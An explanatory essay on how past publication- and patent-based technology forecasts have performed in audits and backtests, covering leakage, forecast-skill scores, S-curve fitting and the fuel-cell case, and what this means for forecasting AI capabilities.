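# What checks of past publication- and patent-based technology forecasts teach about forecasting AI capabilities

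## What these forecasts predict and how they are checked

Technology forecasting means predicting what people will invent, when, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became a structured discipline after the Second World War because the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its military. Many forecasters ask experts. Others make bibliometric forecasts, inferring where a technology is heading by counting papers and patents, tracing the citations between them or analysing their text. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened in energy, materials and biotechnology. The comparison is relevant to the newer practice of using papers, patents, benchmark scores and the amount of computing power used in training to predict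 what AI systems will be able to do.

Daim and Jordan (2008), in *A foresight based on scientific indicators*, searched patents and technical literature on lithium batteries and fuel cells, and concluded that small fuel cells would replace lithium batteries in laptops. Fuel cells make electricity from a fuel such as methanol and can run for as long as someone refills them. According to How-To Geek's *What Happened to Laptop Fuel Cells*, nearly two decades after the enthusiasm for them, buyers still cannot get a fuel-cell laptop and probably never will.

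### What papers, patents and citations record

A scientific paper reports a result that its authors thought worth publishing and that, usually, a journal's reviewers accepted. It tends to appear months after the work, sometimes more than a year, though authors can shorten the wait by posting a preprint. A count of papers on fuel cells measures how much researchers are writing about them, and a paper on a working device adds as much to the count as a paper on why the device keeps failing.

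A patent gives an inventor a temporary exclusive right to an invention in exchange for disclosing how it works. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing and keep it secret until then, and a grant takes two to eight years, according to the OECD's *Patent Statistics Manual* (2009). In the United States, an ordinary applicant now waits about 22 months for an examiner's first response, according to Miller Johnson's *Slowdown on Patent Prosecution Highway (PPH), But Still Twice As Fast* (2026). A count of granted patents therefore covers only inventions that are already several years old. Papers usually show new work earlier, which is why *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a study of forecasting with neural networks, uses publications.

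Patent counts also have gaps that differ from field to field. In a 2006 survey that the OECD manual cites, applicants to the European Patent Office patented about half of their inventions overall, around 70% in electronics and 25% in biotechnology. Electronics firms may file applications on small variations of one invention to keep competitors out. In another survey, owners made no industrial or commercial use of about 40% of their patents. A few patents are worth a great deal and many are worth nothing, so twice as many patents need not mean twice as much useful invention.

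Citations link these documents. A paper's reference list shows which earlier work its authors drew on, and a patent lists earlier patents and papers that bear on whether the invention is new. A document's references are available the day it appears, but the citations it receives accumulate over the following years, as other people read it and publish their own work. Databases also keep adding papers years after publication. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) describes a map of science built in 2013 from Scopus, a large commercial index. Scopus then held 2.17 million papers dated 2012, and by 2018 late additions had raised that number by 11%, to 2.42 million.

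### Attention, improvement and events

Bibliometric forecasts have different targets. Some predict attention, measured by how many papers or patents will appear on a subject. This target is closest to the data, because the forecaster uses past counts to predict later values of the same count. Others predict an improvement rate, which is the percentage by which a technology's measured performance rises or its cost falls each year. Still others predict a dated event, such as a regulator approving a drug, a company starting to sell a product, or an AI system reaching a capability milestone. A capability milestone is a stated task or level of performance that the system either has or has not reached by a given date.

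Portable fuel cells show how much these can differ. In *Analyzing the Direct Methanol Fuel Cell technology in portable applications*, Suominen and Tuominen found that papers and patents on direct methanol fuel cells rose together from the 1990s, a sign of growing attention.

Fuel cells and batteries were closer in performance. In theory a fuel cell could store nearly 5,000 watt-hours per litre, but practical devices stored between 250 and 1,000, and lithium batteries already stored 475. Observers expected batteries to improve by another 5 to 10% a year, which would double their capacity in seven to fourteen years, although physical limits would eventually slow this growth. The fuel cell's prospects therefore depended partly on how fast batteries improved, which a count of fuel-cell papers doesn't measure.

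Predictions of events by a given date did worst. Toshiba had suggested it would sell fuel-cell systems in 2005, and Samsung promised a laptop docking station by the end of 2007. Neither arrived on time. Toshiba launched a charger for mobile devices in 2009, but only in Japan. Worldwide, manufacturers shipped about 9,000 portable fuel cells in 2008, many of them for toys and demonstrations. Buyers cared more about size and weight than cost, so cost alone does not explain the failure. Some analysts had calculated that a fuel cell would be cheaper than a battery after a year of use.

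Even with a correct improvement rate, a forecaster can predict when buyers will switch to a technology only by also knowing which measure of performance matters to them and what level they require. A mature technology may also keep getting cheaper for years after researchers lose interest in writing about it, so a drop in publications need not mean that improvement has stopped.

### Forecasts, backtests and audits

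A true forecast is one that somebody commits to before the outcome is known. A retrospective audit gathers such forecasts after their period has ended and checks them against events. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes Albright's 2002 review of predictions that forecasters made in 1967 about the year 2000. A major advantage of this audit is that the forecasters could not have known the outcomes. The disadvantage is the long wait for the forecast horizon to pass. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, which was 33 years in this case. Old predictions are also often vague, and someone has to judge whether they came true.

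In a backtest, the analyst runs a method on data from before the method was devised and scores it on what followed, without having to wait for the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this immediate feedback lets researchers compare many versions of a method. Klavans and colleagues scored hundreds of thousands of predictions this way, far more than any audit of published forecasts could collect.

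Many studies do neither. Suominen and Tuominen fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off, to their yearly paper counts, with an R² of 0.99. The curve accounts for nearly all the variation in the counts it was fitted to, but R² does not measure how well it predicts later years. A minimal check is a hold-out test, in which the analyst fits the curve to the earlier years of data and scores it on the later ones. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, required such a test along with a clear account of methods and data. Of the 327 articles its reviewers read in full, 25 met all the conditions.

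Audits and backtests score predictions against outcomes. The National Research Council instead holds that a forecast succeeds if people who used it made better decisions than they would have without it. That standard makes sense for whoever commissions a forecast, but audits and backtests can't apply it because nobody can observe the decisions people would have made otherwise.

### Information leakage and survivorship

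A backtest should use only information that a forecaster could have had at the time. Using anything else is called information leakage, and it usually makes a method look better than it is. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) reviewed 20 papers, from 17 fields, about errors in research that uses machine learning. The errors affected 329 studies in total, and all 20 papers reported leakage.

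Sometimes the question itself gives away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2025 reusing a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the grader already has a definite answer, it must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search tools also reveal later information, but less visibly. A search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, returned prominent results about the city's virology institute, probably because the ranking reflected what interested people later, during the pandemic.

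In bibliometric work, information from the future can leak into a forecast through the way analysts group papers. Klavans and colleagues sorted the literature into about 100,000 research clusters, groups of papers that cite one another unusually often. The newer of their two maps placed the papers of 2010 using 69 million references, which existed in 2010, and 39 million citations from later papers, which did not. With those later citations, an algorithm can identify a young research area that nobody could have identified at the time. The team estimated that new citations would move less than 1% of papers to another cluster each year. It still put more trust in forecasts for the years after a map was built, when new papers were assigned to clusters without using later citations.

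Even those forecasts could not have been made in 2014. The team chose the weights for its indicators by looking at how clusters from 2013 and 2014 later grew, then reported scores for 2014. With four weights and about 160,000 cases, the team had little room to tailor the formula to the answers. The number of flags is a more practical problem. The team flagged one and a half times as many clusters as later surged, a number that a forecaster in 2014 would have had to guess.

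Even a small leak of information about outcomes can make a language model's probability forecasts look noticeably more accurate in a backtest. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models this effect. If the leak moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its original value to the true outcome, the error falls to (1 − *w*)² of what it was, because the standard Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome. For example, if a model would forecast 60% without the leak and the event then happens, the squared error is 0.16. Moving the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.04. The paper also proves that backtest scores alone cannot separate leakage from skill, so an analyst needs an outside reference, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the outcomes.

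A study that looks only at successful technologies suffers from survivorship bias. Suppose a historian collects ten technologies that transformed an industry and finds that publications surged before each of them took off. This shows how often successful technologies had a surge beforehand, but a forecaster needs to know how often a surge led to success. To find that out, the study must include failures such as fuel cells for laptops, which also had a surge in publications. Failures are easy to miss because people write less about a company once it has closed.

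### Counting hits, false alarms and misses

Suppose a forecaster surveys many research areas and flags 150 as likely to surge over the next three years. By the end of that period, 100 areas have surged, including 50 of those flagged. The forecast therefore has 50 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses.

Precision is the share of positive predictions that come true: 50/150, or 33%. Recall is the share of events that the forecaster predicted: 50/100, or 50%. The Critical Success Index (CSI) combines them by dividing hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses:

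CSI = 50 / (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%

A US intelligence research programme adopted this level of precision and recall as the least that would be useful to an analyst.

None of these scores gives credit for the areas that the forecaster rightly left out, because that credit can make a poor forecast look accurate when the event is rare. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of tornado or no tornado, and 96.6% were correct. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley gave 100 tornado warnings, of which 28 came true, and missed 23 tornadoes. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, puts the CSI at 23%.

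How good Finley's forecasts were depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens whether or not anyone predicted it. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, a little under 2%, so a hundred warnings issued at random would have caught about two. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, conclude that Finley, who did roughly 15 times as well as chance, had real skill.

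The example of the 150 flags does not give the total number of research areas, so the base rate is unknown. The table shows four possible totals, and precision, recall and CSI are the same for each.

| Research areas in all | Base rate | Hits expected from 150 random flags | Precision divided by base rate | Peirce skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.5 | 33 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 15 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
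| 300 | 33% | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 50% | 75 | 0.67 | −0.50 |

With 10,000 areas, the forecaster did far better than random guessing would have. With 300, random guessing would have done as well, and with 200 it would have done better. The last column shows recall minus the share of non-events that the forecaster wrongly flagged, which is the measure Ebert and Milne prefer for rare events. Random guessing scores zero on this measure at any base rate, but its CSI changes with the base rate. *Definitions of Threat Score, Equitable Threat Score and Bias Score*, from the US weather agency NOAA, notes that CSI also tends to be lower for rarer events. Comparing CSI across fields can therefore mislead.

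The same thing happens with real research clusters. In the 2014 test of their older map, Klavans and colleagues reached a precision of 42.9% in computing and 35.7% in basic physics. But surges were more common in computing (172 of 3,261 clusters) than in physics (10 of 877). Precision was about 8 times the base rate in computing and 31 times in physics, though the physics figure rests on only five hits. The Peirce score is higher for computing, at 0.60 to 0.49, because the forecasts caught a larger share of its surges.

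When a forecast is about clusters, anyone can count the cases in which nothing happened. This isn't possible for a list of predicted inventions, because there is no definite set of devices that failed to appear by, say, 2005. An auditor can still calculate the list's precision, and its recall if there is an agreed list of what did appear, but has no base rate for judging whether the forecaster was skilled or just picked easy targets.

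## The accuracy of past technology forecasts as a whole

Audits of technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 89%. Much of the spread comes from differences in how each team defined success. The figures all measure precision, so they leave out technologies that nobody predicted.

For the largest audit, the US Defense Department commissioned a consultancy, the Tauri Group, to check old forecasts and provide a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported on the first round, which covered about 300 forecasts. Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, prepared the report on a larger round in 2012. According to the trade site New Space Economy, the team reviewed 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts and verified 1,055. This round extended the earlier one, so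 agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

A foundation then paid for a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents and covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology.

Two smaller checks used expert panels. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, scored 81 statements from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020.

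| Audit | Judges | Definition of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Analysts at the consultancy | Event within 30% of the forecast horizon, either side of the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | Analysts at the same firm, usually with two or more sources per forecast | The same | 35% |
| Albright | Eight experts from industry and universities | Average rating of 2 or better on a five-point scale | About 45% |
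| *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* | Ten senior Army scientists | A working system somewhere in the world by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### How the definition changes the score

Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2020. The 30% rule allows an error of nine years either way, so the prediction succeeds if the technology arrives between 2011 and 2029. If it arrives in 2005, the prediction fails under this rule but would have counted as a success in the military audit, which checked only whether the technology existed by 2020. If it arrives in 2025, the prediction succeeds under the 30% rule but would have failed in the audit.

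The military audit also set a low bar for existence, counting a technology if any developed country had tested and demonstrated a complete system, put it on sale or begun using it, even experimentally. The auditors didn't want to mark forecasts down because armies often wait for a war before buying new weapons. The average score was 0.76. Accuracy is 81% if every statement with at least half marks counts as correct, and 89% if a statement need only have pointed to a promising and active line of research. The latter test is very generous, since laboratories can work on something promising for decades without producing it. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) again puts accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition.

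Other choices by the auditors probably lowered the score. They removed caveats, turning "possible by 2020 if the research succeeds" into "available by 2020". They also published in 2018, when the forecasts still had two years to come true.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that each judge on Albright's panel rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one. The scale therefore mixes whether a forecast was right with how impressive it was. A forecast that four judges rated 1 and four rated 3, meaning "not yet", averaged 2 and passed. Forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business scored among the best, and human hibernation scored among the worst.

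Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, in which case they were badly overconfident. The wording is ambiguous, but they put the chances of 25 "less likely" innovations, listed separately, at up to about 83%, which supports Muehlhauser's reading.

The 30% rule causes a different problem when a forecast is about a quantity. Open Philanthropy paid for the follow-up, and its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* objects that Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 30-year population forecast might turn out 5% too high. If the population grows by 1% a year, it reaches the predicted figure about five years late and the forecast succeeds. If it grows by 0.3% a year, it gets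 there about sixteen years late and the forecast fails, even though the forecast was 5% too high in both cases.

### Comparison with a guess

To estimate how often a guesser would succeed, Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. A forecast made *t* years ahead has a window of 1 + 0.6*t* years, so a guess succeeds with probability

(1 + 0.6*t*) / 59

For a ten-year forecast this is 7/59, or 12%. Averaged over all horizons from 1 to 36 years, it is 21%.

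Mullins found no significant difference in success between shorter and longer horizons. But the window for success widens with the horizon, so a guess is more likely to succeed at longer horizons. The table applies the formula to each group, assuming horizons are spread evenly within it. It leaves out twelve failed forecasts that Mullins excluded because their timing errors were extreme.

| Years ahead | Forecasts | Success rate | Expected from guessing |
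|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 | 124 | 34% | 17% |
| 21–36 | 252 | 37% | 31% |

Ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while forecasts of more than twenty years did only slightly better than guessing. So although the success rate was flat, forecasts did worse relative to guessing the further ahead they looked, in line with what Fye and colleagues found. The size of this decline is less certain, because treating 59 years as equally likely is a crude model of what a guesser would have known. Open Philanthropy finds the guessing models in both audits unconvincing and suggests simpler baselines, such as extending the previous trend in a straight line or polling educated people when the forecast is made. Nobody ran such a poll for Kahn and Wiener's list, so we don't know how many of their successes were obvious in 1967.

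Mullins also concluded that all seven forecasting methods in the follow-up beat guessing, but the statistical test could not show this. It tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and none did. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. With only 58 expert forecasts, that shortfall could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that experts beat guessing. New Space Economy reports that six of eight methods beat a random guess in the 2012 audit, but that result may have the same weakness, because the follow-up took its tests from the earlier rounds.

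### Forecasts that nobody scored

All these audits scored only forecasts specific enough to check, so they may overstate the accuracy of forecasters in general. People who commit to a date and a measurable outcome may know more than people who write vaguely.

The accuracy of a vague forecast can't be measured. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Without a definition of "reliable", nobody could have planned around this prediction or can

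now judge whether it came true. Leaving it out therefore doesn't distort the score of the forecasts that people could have used.

This reply works for vague forecasts, but they account for few of the missing ones. In the 2012 audit, analysts set aside 187 of 2,279 forecasts as too vague, incomplete or otherwise unsuitable, and left another 1,037 unverified. In the follow-up, they rejected 8 of 769 and left another 326 unverified because they ran out of time or could not find good enough evidence. Failures may be overrepresented among the unverified forecasts because they tend to leave fewer records. The success rate in the follow-up could be anywhere from 20%, if all 326 failed, to 63%, if all succeeded.

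The analysts gave vague words fixed meanings so that they could score more forecasts. "Soon" meant one to five years and "several" meant four to ten. They treated "likely" and "probably" as "will happen", and dropped forecasts that used "may" or "could". This makes the scoring consistent but discards information about how confident forecasters were. Someone who claimed 90% confidence and was right half the time gets the same score as someone who claimed 50% and was right half the time, though only the second was well calibrated.

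### Whether something happens and when

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, but experts made the largest number of forecasts whose events eventually happened. The team therefore concluded that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

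A plausible reason is that experts know what is feasible and who is working on it, while the date also depends on funding, regulation and customers. But experts could have the largest number of fulfilled forecasts without having the largest share, since the number also depends on how many forecasts they made. "Eventually" is a lenient standard too, because an event can count even if it comes decades late.

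The follow-up supports only the part of the 2013 conclusion about timing. Among events that happened, expert forecasts missed the date by an average of 10 years and quantitative trend forecasts by 5.4 years. But experts were also worse at predicting whether events would happen at all. Only 19 of their 58 forecasts (33%) eventually came true, compared with 52 of 78 quantitative trend forecasts (67%). Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so their poor record is weak evidence about experts in general. A few of them described things that already existed. One predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

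Both audits found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This doesn't show that forecasters avoid being too optimistic, because an auditor can calculate a timing error only for an event that has happened. In the follow-up, 187 of 423 forecasts had no date of occurrence. The average therefore leaves out the most optimistic errors, which are predictions of events that still haven't happened.

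### Computing, and whether AI is easy to forecast

Forecasts about computing were unusually accurate in three of the audits. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in each of the eight other fields. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate, but could not explain why. In the military audit, 38 statements about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, had an average accuracy score of 0.87, while 43 about physical technologies, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

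The military gap is partly due to which statements are on the list. The nine about weapons fired at visible targets include two pairs of contradictory statements. For example, one forecaster predicted that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft, while others predicted that an aircraft's laser would be able to destroy another aircraft. At least two of the nine had to be wrong, which helps explain that category's average of 0.50. The gap between information and physical technologies is statistically significant whether or not half-true forecasts count as correct, though the evidence is weaker if they do not (P = 0.035 instead of 0.0044).

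Albright's explanation of the 1967 result applies to uses of computing that needed cheaper machines, so it does not establish that AI, as a kind of computing, must be easy to forecast too. Computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, and a forecaster could extend those trends to such uses. Rapid improvement also reduces the timing error that results from misjudging how much computing power a use requires. If a forecaster underestimates the requirement by a factor of 32, and the power available for a given price doubles every two years, the forecast is ten years too early. If that power grows by 3% a year, the same mistake makes the forecast more than a century too early.

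This reasoning applies to an AI capability milestone only if the obstacle is a lack of computing power and the forecaster knows roughly how much would be enough. For business computers and satellite television, engineers understood the task and needed better and cheaper equipment. The RAND report of 1964 also predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but it could do little else that people call intelligent, and the forecast includes no definition of which abilities would count.

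The good results for robots are some evidence in favour of the inference. Most judges in the military audit agreed that tanks or guns could operate unmanned and that robotic ground vehicles could scout. But these statements specified no level of skill, and a remote-controlled vehicle could satisfy them. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, notes that the audit covered qualitative features, not numerical performance. Many AI milestones are test scores, so whether a forecast of one is correct depends on the level of performance.

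A more direct check is State of AI Report's *Predictions*, in which the publisher of an annual AI review grades its own twelve-month predictions about the field. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, a success rate of 57% with half credit for the partial ones. That is well below Albright's 80% for computing, even though the horizon was one year instead of 33. The gap does not show that AI is harder to predict, because the publisher mostly chose unlikely events, including company takeovers and spending thresholds, and each had to happen within a year. Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they thought very likely and gave them a third of a century.

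### Papers and patents in the audits

The finding that quantitative methods do better has been used to argue for forecasting from scientific literature. New Space Economy describes a 2024 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that combined data on clusters of papers with expert discussion and cited the Tauri Group's work to support such combinations. But "quantitative" in these audits covers forecasts from any numerical trend, not just trends in scientific literature.

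Nearly all of the follow-up's 80 quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents: a NASA outlook for space (68% successful), a United Nations projection of urban and rural populations (43%), and a UN study of agriculture (20%). None of them is a study of papers or patents. The range of their success rates is wider than the gap between quantitative trend analysis as a whole (48%) and scenarios (30%). The choice of documents and subjects may therefore explain much of the method's apparent advantage.

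Neither the audit of Kahn and Wiener's list nor the audit of the military forecasts tested a bibliometric method. The list came from a think tank's work on the future, and the military forecasts came from a magazine article, a novel, a book and two research projects. The published findings of the Defense Department audits group all quantitative methods together and give no separate success rate for forecasts from papers or patents. A yearly count of papers measures attention, so success in extending numerical trends in population or spacecraft performance is weak evidence that extending a trend in paper counts will work.

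## Growth curves fitted to counts of papers and patents

Forecasters often extend a trend in paper or patent counts by fitting an S-curve to it. New products often spread along such a curve. A few people buy early, many follow, and growth levels off once most of those who want the product have it. Analysts have also fitted S-curves to research on fuel cells and new drugs, and to AI test scores, where the ceiling is at least known to be 100%. If a technology's literature grows this way, a forecaster who knows its position on the curve can estimate how much growth remains and when it will end.

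### From a search to a date

Fitting a growth curve begins with a database search. For direct methanol fuel cells, Suominen and Tuominen searched the Science Citation Index for records that mentioned "fuel cell" and either "direct methanol fuel cell" or "DMFC". They had no published search to copy and chose these terms by trial and error. The search returned 2,128 records.

The analyst then adds up the documents year by year and fits a logistic curve to the running total:

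*N*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of documents published up to year *t*, and *L* is the ceiling. The midpoint *t*₀ is when the total reaches half the ceiling and new documents appear fastest. The rate *r* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *r* = 0.4, the total grows by almost 50% a year while it is small and takes 11 years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

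Suominen and Tuominen used an equivalent formula named after Fisher and Pry, who proposed it in 1971 to describe one technology replacing another. In that case the ceiling is 100% of the market. A count of papers has no ceiling known in advance, so the analyst has to estimate one.

The last step is to infer from the curve how the technology will develop. Suominen and Tuominen judged that research on methanol fuel cells was about halfway to its ceiling, which implies a final total of a little over 4,000 papers. They forecast that rapid growth in papers would end by 2014, when patents would be only halfway to their own ceiling, and that patenting would slow markedly by the end of the decade. They interpreted these dates using a scheme in which a technology passes from basic research through applied research and development to application and social impact. They therefore took a slowdown in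 papers to mean that work would shift towards applications, and they expected significant advances within a few years. The formula contains nothing about products or customers, so this conclusion depends on the scheme, which they acknowledged other scholars had criticised.

A running total is also easy to fit closely with many smooth rising curves, because the total can never fall and each year's figure includes all the earlier ones. The R² of 0.99 for the methanol papers is therefore less impressive than it looks.

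A running total that levels off also implies that people eventually stop publishing on the subject. This is a poor description of technologies that remain in use. *Exploring the fuel-cell technological innovation system* (Weiss, Asna Ashari and Blind, 2024) counted 30,467 papers on combustion-engine vehicles from 1980 to 2019. The yearly number generally rose, although the technology was already about a century old in 1980.

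### Why early counts cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose a forecaster in 2005 finds 180 papers on a new technology, and the total has been growing by almost half each year. Both curves in the table have *r* = 0.4 and fit this history.

| Year | Papers if *L* = 10,000 and *t*₀ = 2015 | Papers if *L* = 40,000 and *t*₀ = 2018.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 25 | 24 |
| 2005 | 180 | 180 |
| 2010 | 1,192 | 1,292 |
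| 2015 | 5,000 | 7,913 |
| 2020 | 8,808 | 25,826 |
| 2025 | 9,820 | 37,234 |

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the formula is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost the same as

*N*(*t*) ≈ *L* exp(−*r* *t*₀) × exp(*r* *t*)

In the early years, the ceiling and the midpoint affect the curve almost entirely through the product *L* exp(−*r* *t*₀). Making the ceiling four times as high barely changes the curve in those years if the midpoint also moves later by ln(4)/*r*, about 3.5 years here. A forecaster can estimate the growth rate and this product from early counts, but many pairs of ceiling and midpoint give the same product.

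Waiting five years hardly helps to tell the two curves apart. In 2010 the two totals differ by 8%, less than the 11% by which late additions raised Scopus's count of 2012 papers. By 2015 the difference is clear, but half of all the papers on the lower curve have already appeared.

The forecast date of maturity is less sensitive than the ceiling. If the forecaster defines maturity as 90% of the ceiling, the lower curve reaches it in mid-2020 and the higher one in early 2024, so a fourfold error in the ceiling moves the date by only three and a half years. The shift is this small only for fast-growing subjects whose growth rate the forecaster has estimated well. At *r* = 0.1, the same error moves the date by 14 years.

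### Tests against a simpler method

*Beyond S-curves* compared S-curves with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own recent values and forecast errors. The data were monthly counts of new papers in 148 subject categories of arXiv, a free online archive. The researchers used each method to forecast the next three years from the first third of a category's history, to imitate an emerging technology, and again from the first two thirds, to imitate an established one. They fitted the curves to the number of new papers each month, unlike in the fuel-cell study, so a plateau meant steady publication instead of none.

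They scored the forecasts mainly by percentage error. If a method predicts 150 papers for a month in which 100 appear, its error is 50%. The median error was 36% for S-curves and 38% for ARIMA, but the mean error was 985% for S-curves and 50% for ARIMA. S-curves were typically about as accurate as ARIMA, but a few of their forecasts were far too high.

These failures occurred in young categories that had not yet started to grow. An S-curve has to contain a period of rapid growth. When the data show none, the fitting procedure can place it immediately after the last observation without worsening the fit to past data. The fitted curve then matches the history closely but forecasts a boom that does not happen.

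The researchers also trained a neural network on many categories at once and tested it on categories kept out of training, which made up at most a tenth of the total. The table shows how all three methods did on the categories kept out of training.

| Method | Emerging: mean error | Emerging: median error | Established: mean error | Established: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 5,876% | 43% | 35% | 23% |
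| ARIMA | 60% | 52% | 50% | 27% |
| Neural network | 43% | 32% | 39% | 25% |

*Beyond S-curves* recommends ARIMA over S-curves. That is sensible advice for emerging technologies, where a forecaster can't tell in advance which S-curve will rise far too high. But for established technologies, S-curves had the lowest percentage errors in the table. A likely reason is that ARIMA tended to extend accelerating growth even when growth was about to slow, whereas S-curves eventually level off. With so few categories, though, the differences among the forecasts for established technologies are too small to show which method is best.

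The neural network's advantage may come partly from information leakage. It was trained on the full histories of other categories, including months after the date its forecasts started from. If papers increased in many categories at once, for instance because more researchers began posting to arXiv, the training data could have included an increase that a real forecaster would not yet have seen. The comparison between S-curves and ARIMA does not have this problem, because both were fitted only to each category's own past.

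### Adding data on related technologies

If a young field's own counts contain too little information, a forecaster can look at the fields it depends on. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, did this with 9.8 million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017. They divided the patents into about 650 fields and used citations to measure how much each field drew on the others. Their model of growth in patenting is

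*g*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ + β Σ *W*ᵢⱼ *g*ⱼ) / (1 − β *W*ᵢᵢ)

where *g*ᵢ is the growth rate of field *i*, *a*ᵢ is the contribution of its own research effort, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of its citations that go to field *j*. The sum covers all the other fields, and β measures how strongly growth in one field carries over to those that cite it. Suppose two technologies would grow by 2% and 5% a year if neither drew on the other. If each instead makes half its citations to the other, and β is 0.5, they grow by 2.75% and 4.25%. In the patent data, the team estimated β at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 over ten.

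In a backtest, the team fitted the model to data from 1947 to 2002 and predicted each field's yearly patents from 2003 to 2017. On average, the model's error was about 20 percentage points lower than ARIMA's. The model did better in 63% of fields, but the improvement was statistically significant in only 41%, and in 18% the model was significantly worse.

A second version of the model used the linked fields' actual later growth rates. Its average gain was 28 points, and it beat ARIMA in 86% of fields. Nobody could have known those growth rates in 2002, so the results are evidence about how technologies develop together and not about forecasting skill. When Pichler and colleagues rewired the citation links at random, the correlation between a field's growth and its neighbours' growth disappeared, which rules out a general rise in patenting as the explanation. But a boom in demand for electronics,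 for example, could still lift several related fields at once without any of them causing the others to grow.

The 20-point gain also comes from forecasts made at a single date. All the fields went through the same recession and the same changes in patent law after 2002, so the 650 fields amount to far fewer than 650 independent tests. The team also sorted old patents using a recent classification, which a forecaster in 2002 would not have had. The model uses a fixed set of fields, so it cannot predict that a new one will appear. It is therefore little help with technologies too new to have their own patent category, and S-curves are also least reliable for those technologies.

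### The forecasts for fuel cells

*Forecasting emerging technologies* (Daim, Rueda and colleagues, 2018) reprints an influential set of forecasts for fuel cells, food safety and optical storage, first published in 2006. The team combined counts of papers and patents with growth curves, scenarios and analogies, and simulated how the technologies would spread. It concluded that the three applications helped to validate the methods. But in 2006 the applications could show only that the methods were usable, not that they were accurate, because the future of these technologies was still unknown. A summary on R&D Today, which Daim recommended, nevertheless presents the approach as a way to forecast adoption.

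Fuel cells are a hard test of that claim. *Forecasting emerging technologies* cites Rueda's earlier model of fuel cells in the US car industry, so cars are a natural place to look for the outcome.

Fuel cell shipments grew quickly at first, rising by 70% worldwide from 2006 to 2007, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *2007 Fuel Cell Technologies Market Report* (2009). Shipments of portable units almost quadrupled between 2005 and 2008, but only to about 9,000. Rapid growth at such an early stage is almost no help in estimating where shipments will level off.

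Far fewer fuel-cell vehicles reached the road than their supporters expected. In 2002 a Japanese industry group projected five million in Japan by 2020, and in 2004 a European project expected at least half a million in Europe by 2015. In the early 2020s the International Energy Agency counted a little over 40,000, less than 1% of the Japanese projection. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues still described them as a tiny fraction of all road vehicles.

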